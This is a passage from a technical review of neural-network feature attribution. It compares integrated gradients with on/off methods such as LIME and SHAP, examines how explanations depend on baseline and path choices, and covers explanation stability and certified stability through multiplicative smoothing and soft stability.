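| VGG-like network | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.75 |
| VGG-like network | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 88 | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 121 | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 159 | 0.35 |

The overlap on the large networks is well above chance, but the methods typically share only two or three of their top five segments. The near-perfect match came from a network that classified only 35% of images correctly. Garreau and Mardaoui used 20 points for integrated gradients, the low end of the usual range, so numerical error may explain some of the disagreement.

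The scores often differed even when the top segments matched. One possible reason is that the methods divide credit differently when several segments are all needed. Garreau and Mardaoui show that if a detector needs p segments, LIME with a wide neighbourhood gives each of them about 1/2^(p−1). If the output is the product of p features that all equal 1, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives each feature 1/p. With five features, each scores about 0.06 under LIME and 0.2 under integrated gradients, but all five tie for first place in both explanations.

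The rankings can also differ, because integrated gradients depends on how the function behaves between off and on. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂² at the input (1, 1), with zero as the off value. Its masked outputs are the same as for "both are needed", so LIME with equal weights and Shapley values give 0.5 to each feature. Integrated gradients gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂, because the output is twice as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁ along the path. This function is smooth, so smoothness alone doesn't make the methods agree.

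The connection disappears for a random forest, because its gradient is zero everywhere except where its output jumps. When a network has useful gradients, computing 20 of them takes much less work than the 1,000 runs in LIME's default settings.

### Choosing the baseline

Integrated gradients depends on the off value just as on/off methods do. If we start the path in the redundancy example at (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 0), the output is 1 along the whole path, so both scores fall from 0.5 to 0.

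Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero and no apparent content, such as a black image. But with a black baseline, black pixels always score zero, just as they do when on/off methods use black as the off value. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, found similar problems with other baselines. A blurred baseline worked badly on blurred photographs, and a noisy one gave very different scores to neighbouring pixels of the same object.

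One response is to average over many baselines. Expected gradients, reviewed in *FRInGe* (2026), draws them from the training data, much like the marginal draws used for masks. No single baseline then determines the scores, but they are still relative to that dataset. *FRInGe* takes its reference point from the network's predictions instead of from images, using the most uncertain prediction to represent "no information".

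*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws baselines from the path itself. If every point on the path is equally likely, the average score becomes

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ α · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The extra factor of α gives more weight to gradients near the input. With this weighting, the scores sum to f(x) minus the average output along the path, instead of f(x) − f(x′), which is the effect of removing all the features.

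Choi and colleagues construct a separate baseline for every image and network. They first change the network's weights by one step in the direction that increases its error on the image, which they call "unlearning". They then adjust the image until the original network's prediction on it resembles the altered network's prediction on the unadjusted image, and use the adjusted image as the baseline. In a test on ResNet-18, the rank correlation between position on the path and the network's confidence was 0.97, compared with 0.69 for ordinary integrated gradients, so confidence rose more steadily. This steadier rise is partly by design, because the baseline is chosen to be a nearby image with lower confidence.

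They also checked whether the total score of a random quarter of the pixels predicted the drop in confidence when those pixels were replaced. The correlation on ResNet-18 rose from 0.06 to 0.12, which is still weak. Across six networks, the method matched or beat the alternatives in all but one case.

The main problem is that the baseline has to stay very close to the image. In the experiments, the total length of the adjustment was 0.25. Spread over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, this would average less than 0.001 per value. Such a baseline can avoid the black image's bias against dark pixels, but it no longer represents the absence of the object in any ordinary sense. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned against such baselines. A tiny, carefully designed change can lower a network's output to zero, as adversarial examples do, and the scores may then reflect that change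 instead of the picture's content.

### Choosing the path

Any path from the baseline to the input that never moves a feature backwards gives scores with the same sum. If we raise x₁ first in the redundancy example, x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. Raising x₂ first swaps the scores. Averaging the scores from these two paths gives the Shapley values. Shapley values are therefore also averages over paths, but each path switches on one feature at a time.

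Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path with axioms. Scores should depend only on the function the network computes, should be zero for a feature the function ignores, and should add up when two networks are added. Together with completeness, these requirements lead to path methods. Among single-path methods, only the straight path always gives equal scores to two interchangeable features with equal values.

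However, Shapley values meet all of these requirements too, and the two methods can disagree. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with zero as the baseline, integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value throughout the path. Shapley values give each feature 0.5, because the output stays at zero until both are on. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that even the proofs that single out integrated gradients do so only after fixing the type of method and the path.

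Satisfying completeness is also no evidence that a method's individual scores are right. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness is valuable because it gives the size and sign of the scores a meaning. But *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a family of methods that divide up the change in output at each step of the path, and their scores have the right total however the change is divided, as long as the shares at each step sum to one.

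A better argument for the straight path applies inside a network, where the choice of coordinates is often arbitrary. Rotating the axes doesn't change a straight line, but it does change the points that masks produce. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). Switching off one coordinate produces (1, 0) or (0, 1). If we rotate the axes so that one of them points at the input, the other coordinate is already zero, and masks can produce only the baseline or the input. We might require that a direction in which the input and baseline don't differ get no credit, no matter which axes we use. Only the straight path guarantees this for every function. The argument is less relevant to pixels and table columns, which have natural axes, and it doesn't help us choose a baseline.

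The straight path can also avoid some of the strange inputs that masks create. A path from a black image passes through darker copies of the photograph instead of pictures full of black squares. For other data, the intermediate points can be meaningless. No patient can have a value of 0.5 in a column that records smoking as 0 or 1, and a point between the numbers that represent two words usually doesn't correspond to any word. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that even a path between two realistic states of a physical system can pass through states with no physical meaning. It still presents an explicit baseline as an advantage, because it makes clear which comparison the scores describe.

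Several methods change the path to avoid such points or noisy gradients. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists one that gradually sharpens a blurred image, one that changes features with small gradients first, and others that follow realistic images produced by a generative model. These methods can keep the path closer to the kind of images the network was trained on, but a path built with a generative model also depends on which images that model has learned to produce. Changing the path can change the scores even when the network, input and baseline stay the same.

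## How much does each explanation change when the input changes slightly?

If a network's output changes slowly with its input, the effect of switching a feature off to a fixed value also changes slowly. The gradient can still change abruptly, because it is stable only if the output's curvature is also small. But many on/off explanations use random masks, bins or off values that depend on the input, any of which can make the scores unstable.

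### Two measures of explanation stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, measure the largest change in the scores per unit of change in the input. If φ(x) is the list of scores at x, this local Lipschitz ratio is

max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over all inputs x′ within a chosen distance of x. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the scores within a radius r:

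max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r

The earlier network with two neurons shows the difference. Its gradient is (6, 3) on one side of the line x₁ = x₂ and (7, 2) on the other, so crossing the line changes the gradient by √2 ≈ 1.41. With a radius of 1, the two measures give these results for its gradient:

| Input | Distance to the border | Max-sensitivity | Local Lipschitz ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
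| (1, 2) | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2 |
| (1, 1.01) | 0.007 | 1.41 | 200 |

The ratio grows without limit as the input approaches the border. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores do. Yeh and colleagues estimate it by randomly sampling nearby inputs, but the samples can miss the largest change, so the true maximum may be higher than the estimate.

Gradients and removal effects have different units, so comparing their raw changes is not very informative. Yeh and colleagues therefore multiply each gradient by the feature's distance from its off value before comparing it with removal effects.

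Both measures also count changes that leave the ranking of the features intact. For example, a logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Its gradient shrinks as that probability approaches 1, but the features always keep the same order. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines stability so that multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't count as a change.

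### Bounded slope and bounded curvature

Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, so that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖. Let x₋ᵢ be the input x with feature i switched off. The removal effect is aᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ), and for two inputs x and x′ we get

|aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x₋ᵢ) − f(x′₋ᵢ)| ≤ 2L‖x − x′‖

The last step works because the off value is the same for both inputs, so switching off feature i can't move them further apart. The bound also holds for exact Shapley values, which average such differences over many masks. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that the network's constant L also applies to every masked output, whether the off values are fixed or drawn at random from all the training data.

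The factor of 2 is sometimes necessary. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at x₁ = 1, with an off value of −1, the removal effect of x₁ is x₂ − (−x₂) = 2x₂. Near x₂ = 0, the output changes by about 1 per unit of x₂, while the removal effect changes by 2.

The same L limits the length of the gradient, so two gradients can differ by at most 2L, but they can differ by that much even when the inputs are arbitrarily close together. For example, the function f(x) = |x| has L = 1, and its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The gradients at −0.001 and 0.001 therefore differ by 2, while the removal effect, with zero as the off value, is 0.001 at both inputs.

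To prevent such jumps, we need to limit the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes (K in the earlier error bound). In the sine example, x + 0.01·sin(1000x), L is only 11 but K is 10,000. Moving x from 1 to 1.002 reverses the gradient's sign but changes the removal effect, which is about 1, by less than 0.005.

A large L makes the guarantee for removal effects weak. The function f(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−1000(x − 1))) acts like a very steep classifier, with L = 250. Its output is 0.007 at x = 0.995 and 0.993 at x = 1.005. Since the output is practically zero at x = 0, the removal effect also rises from 0.007 to 0.993 over that step of 0.01, so the explanation is unstable because the prediction is unstable. A random forest has no finite L because its output jumps, and its removal effects can jump too.

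The gradient can also be steadier than the removal effect. For f(x) = x², the gradient changes by 2 per unit of x everywhere. At x = 100, the removal effect with zero as the off value changes by about 200 per unit. Relative to their sizes at that point, the removal effect changes by about 2% and the gradient by 1%.

### Fragile gradient maps and smoother training

In 2019, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that minor changes to an image can lead to substantially different feature scores while the prediction stays the same, as Lin and colleagues recount. In the same year, Dombrowski and colleagues traced the problem to curvature. Tang and colleagues write the relationship as

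∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ

where H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the output.

One way to limit the curvature is to replace ReLU with softplus, log(1 + exp(βz))/β, which rounds off the corner at zero. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 there, while the slope of softplus changes by at most β/4 per unit of z. This makes K finite, but K can still be large after many layers. Tang and colleagues point out that explanations were still easy to manipulate in networks that already used softplus.

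They therefore trained small image classifiers so that their gradients would vary less near the training images. They then altered the images slightly, aiming to change the gradient maps but not the predictions, and compared the maps before and after. For clothing images under the largest change tested, the rank correlation between the two maps was 0.686 with the extra training and 0.536 for the baseline, a softplus network without it. The overlap between the most important pixels was 0.702 with the extra training and 0.484 for the baseline. The new method did better in 23 of 24 comparisons on clothing and handwritten digits. Accuracy on clothing was 88.4% in the networks tested against the smallest changes and 87.0% in those tested against the largest, while accuracy on digits stayed at about 99%.

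Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola go further and build the explanation into the model. Their network computes

f(x) = θ₁(x)·h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)·hₖ(x)

where the hᵢ are features or learned concepts and the weights θᵢ(x) serve as the scores. A penalty during training keeps the weights close to the actual slopes of the output with respect to those concepts, so the model behaves like a linear one near each input. Its explanations were consistently much more stable than those of the gradient and on/off methods they tested. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty. This approach is only available to someone who can choose the model before training it.

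Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also tested explanation methods by adding slight noise to a handwritten digit. The probability an ordinary network assigned to its prediction changed by at most 0.0001, but the explanations changed considerably. In their worst-case searches, LIME and SHAP were among the methods most affected. The 2L bound doesn't rule this out, because it applies to exact scores and the researchers estimated the LIME and SHAP scores from 100 samples each.

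### How much averaging gradients helps

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, has a stability guarantee even for ReLU networks. Agarwal and colleagues prove that its expected scores change by at most a constant proportional to 1/σ per unit of change in the input, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. They give the constant as G/(2σ), where G is the maximum length of the gradient. The number of features doesn't appear in this constant. The same guarantee covers C-LIME because its expected scores are the same as SmoothGrad's.

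We can test the printed constant on f(x) = |x|, where G is 1. The averaged gradient at x is the probability that the noisy input is positive minus the probability that it is negative:

SmoothGrad(x) = 2Φ(x/σ) − 1

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The slope of this function at zero is 2/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.80/σ, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.50/σ. With σ = 0.1, moving from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the score by 0.16, but the bound with the printed constant is 0.10.

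The cause appears to be a missing factor of 2 in the proof. Let p and q be the noise distributions around the two inputs. The two averaged gradients can differ by at most G·∫|p − q|. The proof replaces this integral with the total variation distance, which is half as large. Restoring the factor gives G/σ. Calculating the integral directly for two Gaussians of equal width gives a slightly tighter constant of about 0.80·G/σ, which the function |x| reaches exactly. The 1/σ scaling is still correct, so doubling the noise halves the bound.

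The theorem is about expected scores, but a program uses a finite number of draws. With 50 draws, the score for |x| is the average of 50 gradients, each 1 or −1. If we reuse the same draws for each input, the score still jumps whenever one noisy copy crosses zero, but by 0.04 instead of 2. Fresh draws for each input add random variation, with a standard error of about 0.14 near zero.

Agarwal and colleagues tested stability on their small networks by comparing each input's explanation with those of ten close neighbours. The largest change for each input, averaged over inputs, approached zero as they added samples, and for SmoothGrad it levelled off after about 200. They used noise ten times as wide as the typical distance to a neighbour along each feature, so the region sampled around each input mostly overlapped with those around its neighbours.

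Averaging gradients along a path from a baseline doesn't give the same protection. In the earlier example f = min(x₁, x₂), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, so the scores are (1, 0) at (1, 1.001) and (0, 1) at (1.001, 1), even though these points are 0.0014 apart and L is 1. The Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5) at both points.

Yeh and colleagues measured max-sensitivity for several methods, with the gradients multiplied by the distance from the off value:

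| Explanation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.28 | 1.15 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.35 | 0.93 | not tested |
| Scores fitted to the removal of squares | 0.24 | 0.99 | 1.33 |

Adding SmoothGrad roughly halved the sensitivity on MNIST and ImageNet but did little or nothing on CIFAR-10. The two removal methods were more stable than the plain gradient on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But on ImageNet, the fit to removed squares was the least stable explanation, so the theoretical advantage of removal doesn't always hold in practice. Estimating so many pixel scores from random squares may add variation.

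### When switching features is unstable

Random variation between runs with different masks can look like sensitivity to the input. In the redundancy example, 100 random orders give a standard error of 0.05, so two independent runs typically differ by about 0.07. Suppose we run the program once at (1, 1) and once at (1.01, 1). The exact Shapley values are the same at both inputs, but the measured ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input is about 0.07/0.01 = 7. With 10,000 orders, it falls to about 0.7. If we move the inputs closer together without adding samples, the ratio grows without limit.

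Some of the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found in LIME and SHAP may therefore come from sampling. But they could run only 40 evaluations per search for LIME, compared with 200 for the other methods, so they may have missed LIME's worst cases.

Using the same masks for both inputs keeps differences between masks from affecting the comparison. Each score is then a fixed weighted sum of the network's outputs on the masked inputs, so if those outputs change at a limited rate, the score does too. But the sampling error remains, and LIME can still replace one feature with another when it selects a limited number of them.

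The bound doesn't hold with bins, because the off values change with the input. In the earlier example with f(x) = x/10, moving from 6.99 to 7.01 crosses a bin border and raises the score from 0.125 to 0.5. The ratio of the change in score to the change in input is 0.375/0.02 = 18.75, while the bound for a fixed off value would be 0.2. C-LIME has a stability guarantee partly because it leaves out the bins that LIME uses by default. Image segments might cause a similar problem if a slight change to a photograph moves their borders.

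Conditional draws also depend on the input, since they come from cases that match the features left on. Suppose a model outputs x₁, which is 0 or 1, and ignores x₂. In the training data, x₁ is 1 in 10% of cases with x₂ below 5 and in 90% of the others. These are the removal effects of x₁ at two nearby inputs:

| Input | Output | Average output with x₁ off | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4.99) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
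| (1, 5.01) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The effect changes by 0.8 over a step of 0.02, although the model doesn't use x₂. The jump comes entirely from the data.

When an explanation keeps only the highest-scoring features, a tiny change in scores can completely change which features it keeps. If two features have removal effects of 0.501 and 0.500, and a slight change to the input reverses their order, an explanation that keeps only the top feature switches from one to the other. This affects every method, including those with very stable scores.

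### Stability of removal-based explanations

Lin and colleagues combine the choice of off value with the formula that turns masked outputs into scores. For exact Shapley values, Banzhaf values and occlusion with fixed or marginal off values, they prove that the whole list of scores obeys

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖

The factor √d appears because each of the d scores can change by up to 2L per unit of change in the input. With 11 features, the bound is about 6.6L.

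When the missing features are drawn conditional on the features that remain, L + 2BM replaces L. B is the largest absolute output, and M limits how fast the distribution of the missing features changes as the remaining features change. If the features are independent, M is zero. For two normally distributed features with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ > 0, the formula gives M = ½√(2ρ/(1 − ρ²)). With L = B = 1, the factor L + 2BM is 2.2 at a correlation of 0.5, 4.1 at 0.9, 11 at 0.99 and infinite at 1.

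Lin and colleagues checked the theory on a logistic regression with four features, two of them perfectly correlated, by measuring how much the Shapley values changed between the two inputs in each of 2,500 pairs. The changes stayed within the bounds for fixed and marginal off values. They were larger for conditional draws but still finite, so the infinite bound was far too loose. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their results are conservative, because L depends on the steepest point anywhere in the input space.

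The shared factor of 2√d also hides differences between the formulas. Suppose a slight change to the input lowers the output by 1 when every feature is on and has no effect under any other mask. Every occlusion score then falls by 1, every Shapley value by 1/d and every Banzhaf value by 1/2^(d−1). With 11 features, these drops are 1, 0.09 and 0.001. Lin and colleagues prove that, for a given total squared change across all the masked outputs, Banzhaf values have the best worst-case stability in a broad class of formulas, and Shapley values have the best among those whose scores sum to the total change in output.

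One way to test whether a smaller L helps is to train networks with weight decay, which discourages large weights. On 4,898 records of white wine with 11 measurements each, stronger weight decay made the exact Shapley values steadier with all three kinds of off value. Trends were similar on handwritten digits and two sets of photographs. Rank correlations gave similar results, so the improvement wasn't just due to smaller scores. Accuracy hardly changed on three of the four datasets, but strong weight decay could reduce it on a ten-class version of ImageNet.

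Weight decay also makes gradients more stable, because small weights limit both slope and curvature. So it isn't a reason to prefer one kind of explanation over the other.

The choice of off value has the opposite effect when the model changes instead of the input. Lin and colleagues compared two logistic regressions with weights (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1) on data where the first two features are always equal, so the models agree on every realistic input. Their Shapley values were nearly identical with conditional draws but could be very different with fixed or marginal off values. Whether the similarity under conditional draws is an advantage depends on the question, because it hides the fact that the models use different features.

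### Stable explanations that carry no information

An explanation can be too stable. Lin and colleagues replaced all of a wine network's weights with random ones, so the old and new explanations should have been unrelated. The correlation between the old and new removal scores was nearly zero, but it was around 0.5 for integrated gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the input. Both of these methods multiply slopes by the feature's distance from its off value. That distance is the same for both networks, which may account for much of the remaining similarity.

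An explanation that gives the same scores for every input has the lowest possible max-sensitivity, as Yeh and colleagues point out. Lin and colleagues make the same point about a formula that sets every score to zero. Low sensitivity is therefore evidence for an explanation only if we also know that its scores describe the model.

Yeh and colleagues also object that some sensitivity may be correct. If the model's behaviour changes between two nearby inputs, its explanation should change too. They do prove that, under certain conditions, smoothing can make an explanation both more stable and more accurate about larger changes to the input.

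For f(x) = |x|, the plain gradient correctly gives the slope as −1 at x = −0.001 and 1 at x = 0.001, a jump of 2. SmoothGrad with σ = 1 gives scores of about −0.0008 and 0.0008 at the same inputs. These scores barely differ, but both are much too close to zero to show how a small step in x changes the output.

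## Do selected features keep their prediction when others are switched back on?

The features that common explanation methods select can easily lose their prediction when we switch others back on. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) kept the 25% of patches that SHAP scored highest in a photograph of a goldfish. A vision transformer still predicted "goldfish", but adding one more patch changed its prediction to "axolotl". Several methods can guarantee more stability, but each does so only for certain models and changes.

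### From scores to a selection

Whichever method the scores come from, keeping the k highest gives a mask, so we can run the network on the selection. Xue and colleagues define four properties:

- A selection is consistent if it gives the same prediction as the full input.
- It is stable if every mask that includes all the selected features gives the same prediction as the selection alone.
- It is incrementally stable with radius r if this holds for every mask that adds up to r features to the selection.
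- It is decrementally stable with radius r if this holds for every mask that removes up to r unselected features from the full input.

The earlier three-feature model shows the difference. The features contribute 0.3, 1.0 and −0.8 to the output, and the decision is "yes" above 0.4:

| Features on | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 1.0 | yes |
| x₁, x₂ | 1.3 | yes |
| x₂, x₃ | 0.2 | no |
| all three | 0.5 | yes |

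The earlier selection of x₂ is consistent but unstable. Both its radii are 0, because adding x₃ to the selection changes the decision, and so does removing x₁ from the full input. Selecting both x₁ and x₂ is stable, because the decision is "yes" with or without x₃.

Suppose x₃ is 1, so that the gradient's three slopes are 3, 0.1 and −0.8. Selecting only the feature with the highest slope keeps x₁. On its own, x₁ gives an output of 0.3 and therefore a "no", so this selection isn't even consistent.

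Xue and colleagues also describe a greedy method that doesn't require choosing k in advance. It adds features one at a time in ranked order until the selection is consistent and has the required radii. If both radii must be at least 1, the gradient ranking and the removal ranking each lead to the stable selection of x₁ and x₂. A poor ranking can make the selection much larger than necessary, and selecting every feature is always stable, so we have to consider a selection's size as well as its stability.

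Checking stability exactly can take a huge number of runs. If k of d features are selected, each of the other d − k can be on or off, which gives 2^(d−k) masks to check. With 16 of 64 patches selected, that is about 281 trillion masks. Checking only the masks that switch on at most two more patches takes 1,177 runs, but allowing up to ten takes 8.7 billion.

### Multiplicative smoothing

Xue and colleagues avoid this search by changing the model. Multiplicative smoothing replaces a classifier h with its average over random masks:

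f(x) = E[h(x ⊙ s)]

The random mask s leaves each feature on with probability λ, and ⊙ multiplies the input and the mask entry by entry, so the off value is zero. If we also apply a mask m of our own, the smoothed output is

g(m) = E[h(x ⊙ m ⊙ s)]

The classifier sees a feature only if both masks leave it on.

Suppose m and m′ differ only in feature i. The classifier's input then differs only when s leaves that feature on, which happens with probability λ. The probability of a class can change by at most 1 when the input differs, so flipping one entry of the mask changes the average by at most λ. Flipping r entries changes it by at most rλ.

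Let p_A be the smoothed probability of the predicted class and p_B that of the runner-up. Adding r features can lower p_A by at most rλ and raise any other class's probability by at most rλ. Apart from an exact tie, the prediction can't change as long as 2rλ is no larger than the confidence gap p_A − p_B. The guaranteed radius is therefore

r = (p_A − p_B) / (2λ)

rounded down to a whole number. With a gap of 0.6 and λ = 1/8, the formula gives 2.4, so the guarantee covers any two added features. For incremental stability, we measure the gap with only the selected features on. For decremental stability, we measure it on the full input, and we have to check consistency separately.

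The gap can't exceed 1, so the radius can't exceed 1/(2λ). With λ = 1/8, the basic method can certify at most 4 of 64 patches, however confident the model is. If 16 patches are selected, full stability would require both radii to reach 24, half of the 48 unselected patches. λ would then have to be 1/48 or less, and the classifier would see an average of only 1.3 patches per random mask.

For such small radii, one could check every mask instead of smoothing the model. Two added patches require 1,177 runs, which is practical for many networks, and the result would apply to the original model. Smoothing saves more work at a radius of 4, where there are 213,053 masks.

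The more common kind of smoothing adds noise instead of multiplying by it. Adding noise to the mask could turn a zero into 0.1, so the classifier would receive a faint version of a feature that is supposed to be off. Multiplying by s avoids this because zeros in the mask stay zero.

Xue and colleagues compute the average exactly with a fixed set of 64 related masks, rather than all 2⁶⁴ possible masks for 64 patches. This works because the proof only requires each feature to be on with probability λ, and the features don't have to be independent. The researchers assign each feature a starting position on a circle with 64 places, then turn the circle one place at a time to produce each mask. A feature is on whenever it is in the first λ share of the circle, so with λ = 1/8, each feature is on in exactly 8 of the 64 masks. The smoothed prediction takes 64 runs and has no sampling error, so the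 guarantee is certain.

This guarantee applies to the smoothed model, whose predictions can differ from the original's. With λ = 1/2 in the three-feature example, all eight masks are equally likely, and only three give "yes": x₂ alone, x₁ with x₂, and all three features. Averaging the decisions gives "yes" a probability of 3/8, so the smoothed model predicts "no" for the full input, while the original predicts "yes".

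### How well smoothing works in practice

Xue and colleagues tested Vision Transformer and ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs divided into 64 patches, and the language model RoBERTa on the sentiment of tweets. Before testing, they trained each network further on masked inputs, separately for each value of λ, so the certified models differ from the originals in their weights as well as in the averaging.

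Accuracy fell as λ decreased, most sharply for ResNet50. Xue and colleagues suspect that the transformers' design makes them more resilient to missing features, which fits the earlier results on missingness bias. They describe the overall loss of accuracy as small, but Jin and colleagues, whose team includes Xue and Wong, later called the trade-off severe.

The guaranteed radii were larger for decremental than for incremental stability, because the classifier is usually more confident when most of the picture is visible. The guaranteed radii also appeared to be much smaller than the true ones. When Xue and colleagues searched 250 images for added patches that would change the prediction, the prediction often stayed the same with additions covering up to half the input. However, a failed search doesn't prove that no such patches exist, so the true radii lie between the guaranteed and the observed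 ones.

Xue and colleagues also used the greedy method to compare rankings from LIME, SHAP, plain gradients and integrated gradients. For 250 inputs per model, they added features until the selection was consistent and had both radii of at least 1. SHAP tended to need the fewest features and plain gradients the most. For the same number of features, SHAP's selections also generally gave higher accuracy, and those from plain gradients tended to do poorly. But many of the differences in selection size were small, especially for the two image networks, and the researchers do not consider the comparison decisive.

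### Soft stability

A selection is unstable if adding even one combination of features changes the prediction, even if millions of other combinations leave it unchanged. Jin and colleagues therefore measure a stability rate, which is the share of masks that keep the selection's prediction, among all masks that add at most r features to it. They call a guarantee about this rate "soft stability".

If x₂ is selected in the three-feature model, the stability rate at radius 1 is 2/3, because the decision is "yes" for x₂ alone and for x₁ with x₂, but not for x₂ with x₃. Radius 2 also includes the full input, where the decision is "yes", so the rate rises to 3/4. As the radius grows, the stability rate can therefore rise, whereas a guarantee that the decision holds for every mask can only become harder to satisfy.

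We can estimate the rate by drawing masks at random and running the original network on them. To be within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

masks. With an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.1, this is 150 masks. The number doesn't depend on how many features there are, because we are estimating only one proportion.

If none of the sampled masks changes the prediction, a smaller sample is enough for a different statement. If more than a share ε of all the masks changed the prediction, the chance of drawing N masks without seeing a failure would be less than (1 − ε)^N. Keeping this chance at or below δ requires

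N ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε)

With the same values of 0.1, the test needs 22 masks. If the prediction stays the same for all 22, we can be 90% confident that no more than 10% of the masks change it. Jin and colleagues call this a certificate of hard stability, their name for incremental stability, but it only bounds the share of failures. With 49 of 196 patches selected and a radius of 2, there are 10,879 masks, so more than 1,000 could still change the prediction. Jin and colleagues used 150 masks for this test too. If all 150 succeed, the bound falls to about 1.5%, or 165 masks. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical guarantee may not be enough in some high-stakes settings.

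A large radius can also be misleading. Every mask within the radius is equally likely to be drawn, and far more masks add about half of the unselected features than nearly all of them. With 147 unselected patches and a radius of 100, almost every draw adds between 60 and 90. The rate at radius 100 therefore reflects the effect of adding about 74 patches, and a larger radius would hardly change it. Jin and colleagues mention an alternative that adds exactly r features, which would avoid this problem.

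The stability rate compares each mask's prediction with the prediction from the selected features, so a high rate doesn't show that the selection preserves the original prediction either. If a ResNet classifies a heavily masked photograph as a "crossword puzzle" and keeps doing so as more patches appear, the selection has a high stability rate but doesn't explain the original label. We should therefore also check consistency, which takes only two more runs.

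### Which selections are more stable?

Jin and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, another gradient-based method called MFABA and random selection on 2,000 ImageNet images and 10,653 tweets. In each case, they kept the top 25% of features and used zero as the off value.

On the image networks, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and all four methods did better than random selection. On RoBERTa, the methods were harder to tell apart. The image results favour on/off explanations, but the test masks features, which is also how LIME and SHAP obtain their scores. The comparison doesn't include plain gradients. Jin and colleagues point out that the results could depend on the patch shape, the 25% cutoff and the masking method.

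The sampling method also gave useful results at much larger radii than multiplicative smoothing, which cannot certify anything beyond 1/(2λ). The two methods guarantee different things, although Jin and colleagues describe their sampling guarantees as stronger. Smoothing covers every mask within a small radius for an altered model, while sampling covers most masks within a larger radius for the original model. On RoBERTa, the smoothing guarantees could also be competitive at small radii, but only with λ = 0.125.

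In tests with random selections on 200 images and 200 tweets, Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, generally raised the stability rate. The rate rose most for ResNet50 and ResNet18, and more for RoBERTa than for Vision Transformer. Mild smoothing largely preserved accuracy, which fell more gradually for the transformers. But mild smoothing gives almost no guarantee of the stricter kind, because even at λ = 0.5 the largest possible radius is 1.

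To explain the improvement, they write the masked output as a sum of terms, one for each set of features. Unlike a term in the Fourier expansion, each term contributes only when all its features are on. Under smoothing, those features must also all stay on under the random mask, so a term with k features is multiplied by λᵏ. Smoothing therefore weakens interactions more than single effects. With λ = 0.5, single effects fall to a half, effects of pairs to a quarter and effects of triples to an eighth.

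Jin and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the stability rate. If the bound is 1 − Q/γ for the original model, it rises to at least 1 − λQ/γ after smoothing. Q measures how much the added features can change the output, and γ is the distance from the selection's output to the decision boundary. If Q/γ is 0.4, smoothing with λ = 0.5 raises the bound from 0.6 to 0.8.

This comparison holds γ fixed, but smoothing can also move the output closer to the decision boundary. Suppose the features' effects add up, the output is zero with every feature off, and the decision depends on the output's sign. Smoothing then multiplies every masked output by λ, including the output for the selection, so no decision changes and the stability rate stays the same. The experiments are therefore better evidence for mild smoothing than the bound is.

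### Finding the smallest selection

Testing a given selection by sampling takes little computation, but finding the smallest good selection can be much harder. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues study this problem in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (2021) for functions whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. They fix the selected features, give all the others random values, and require the output to stay the same with at least a chosen probability.

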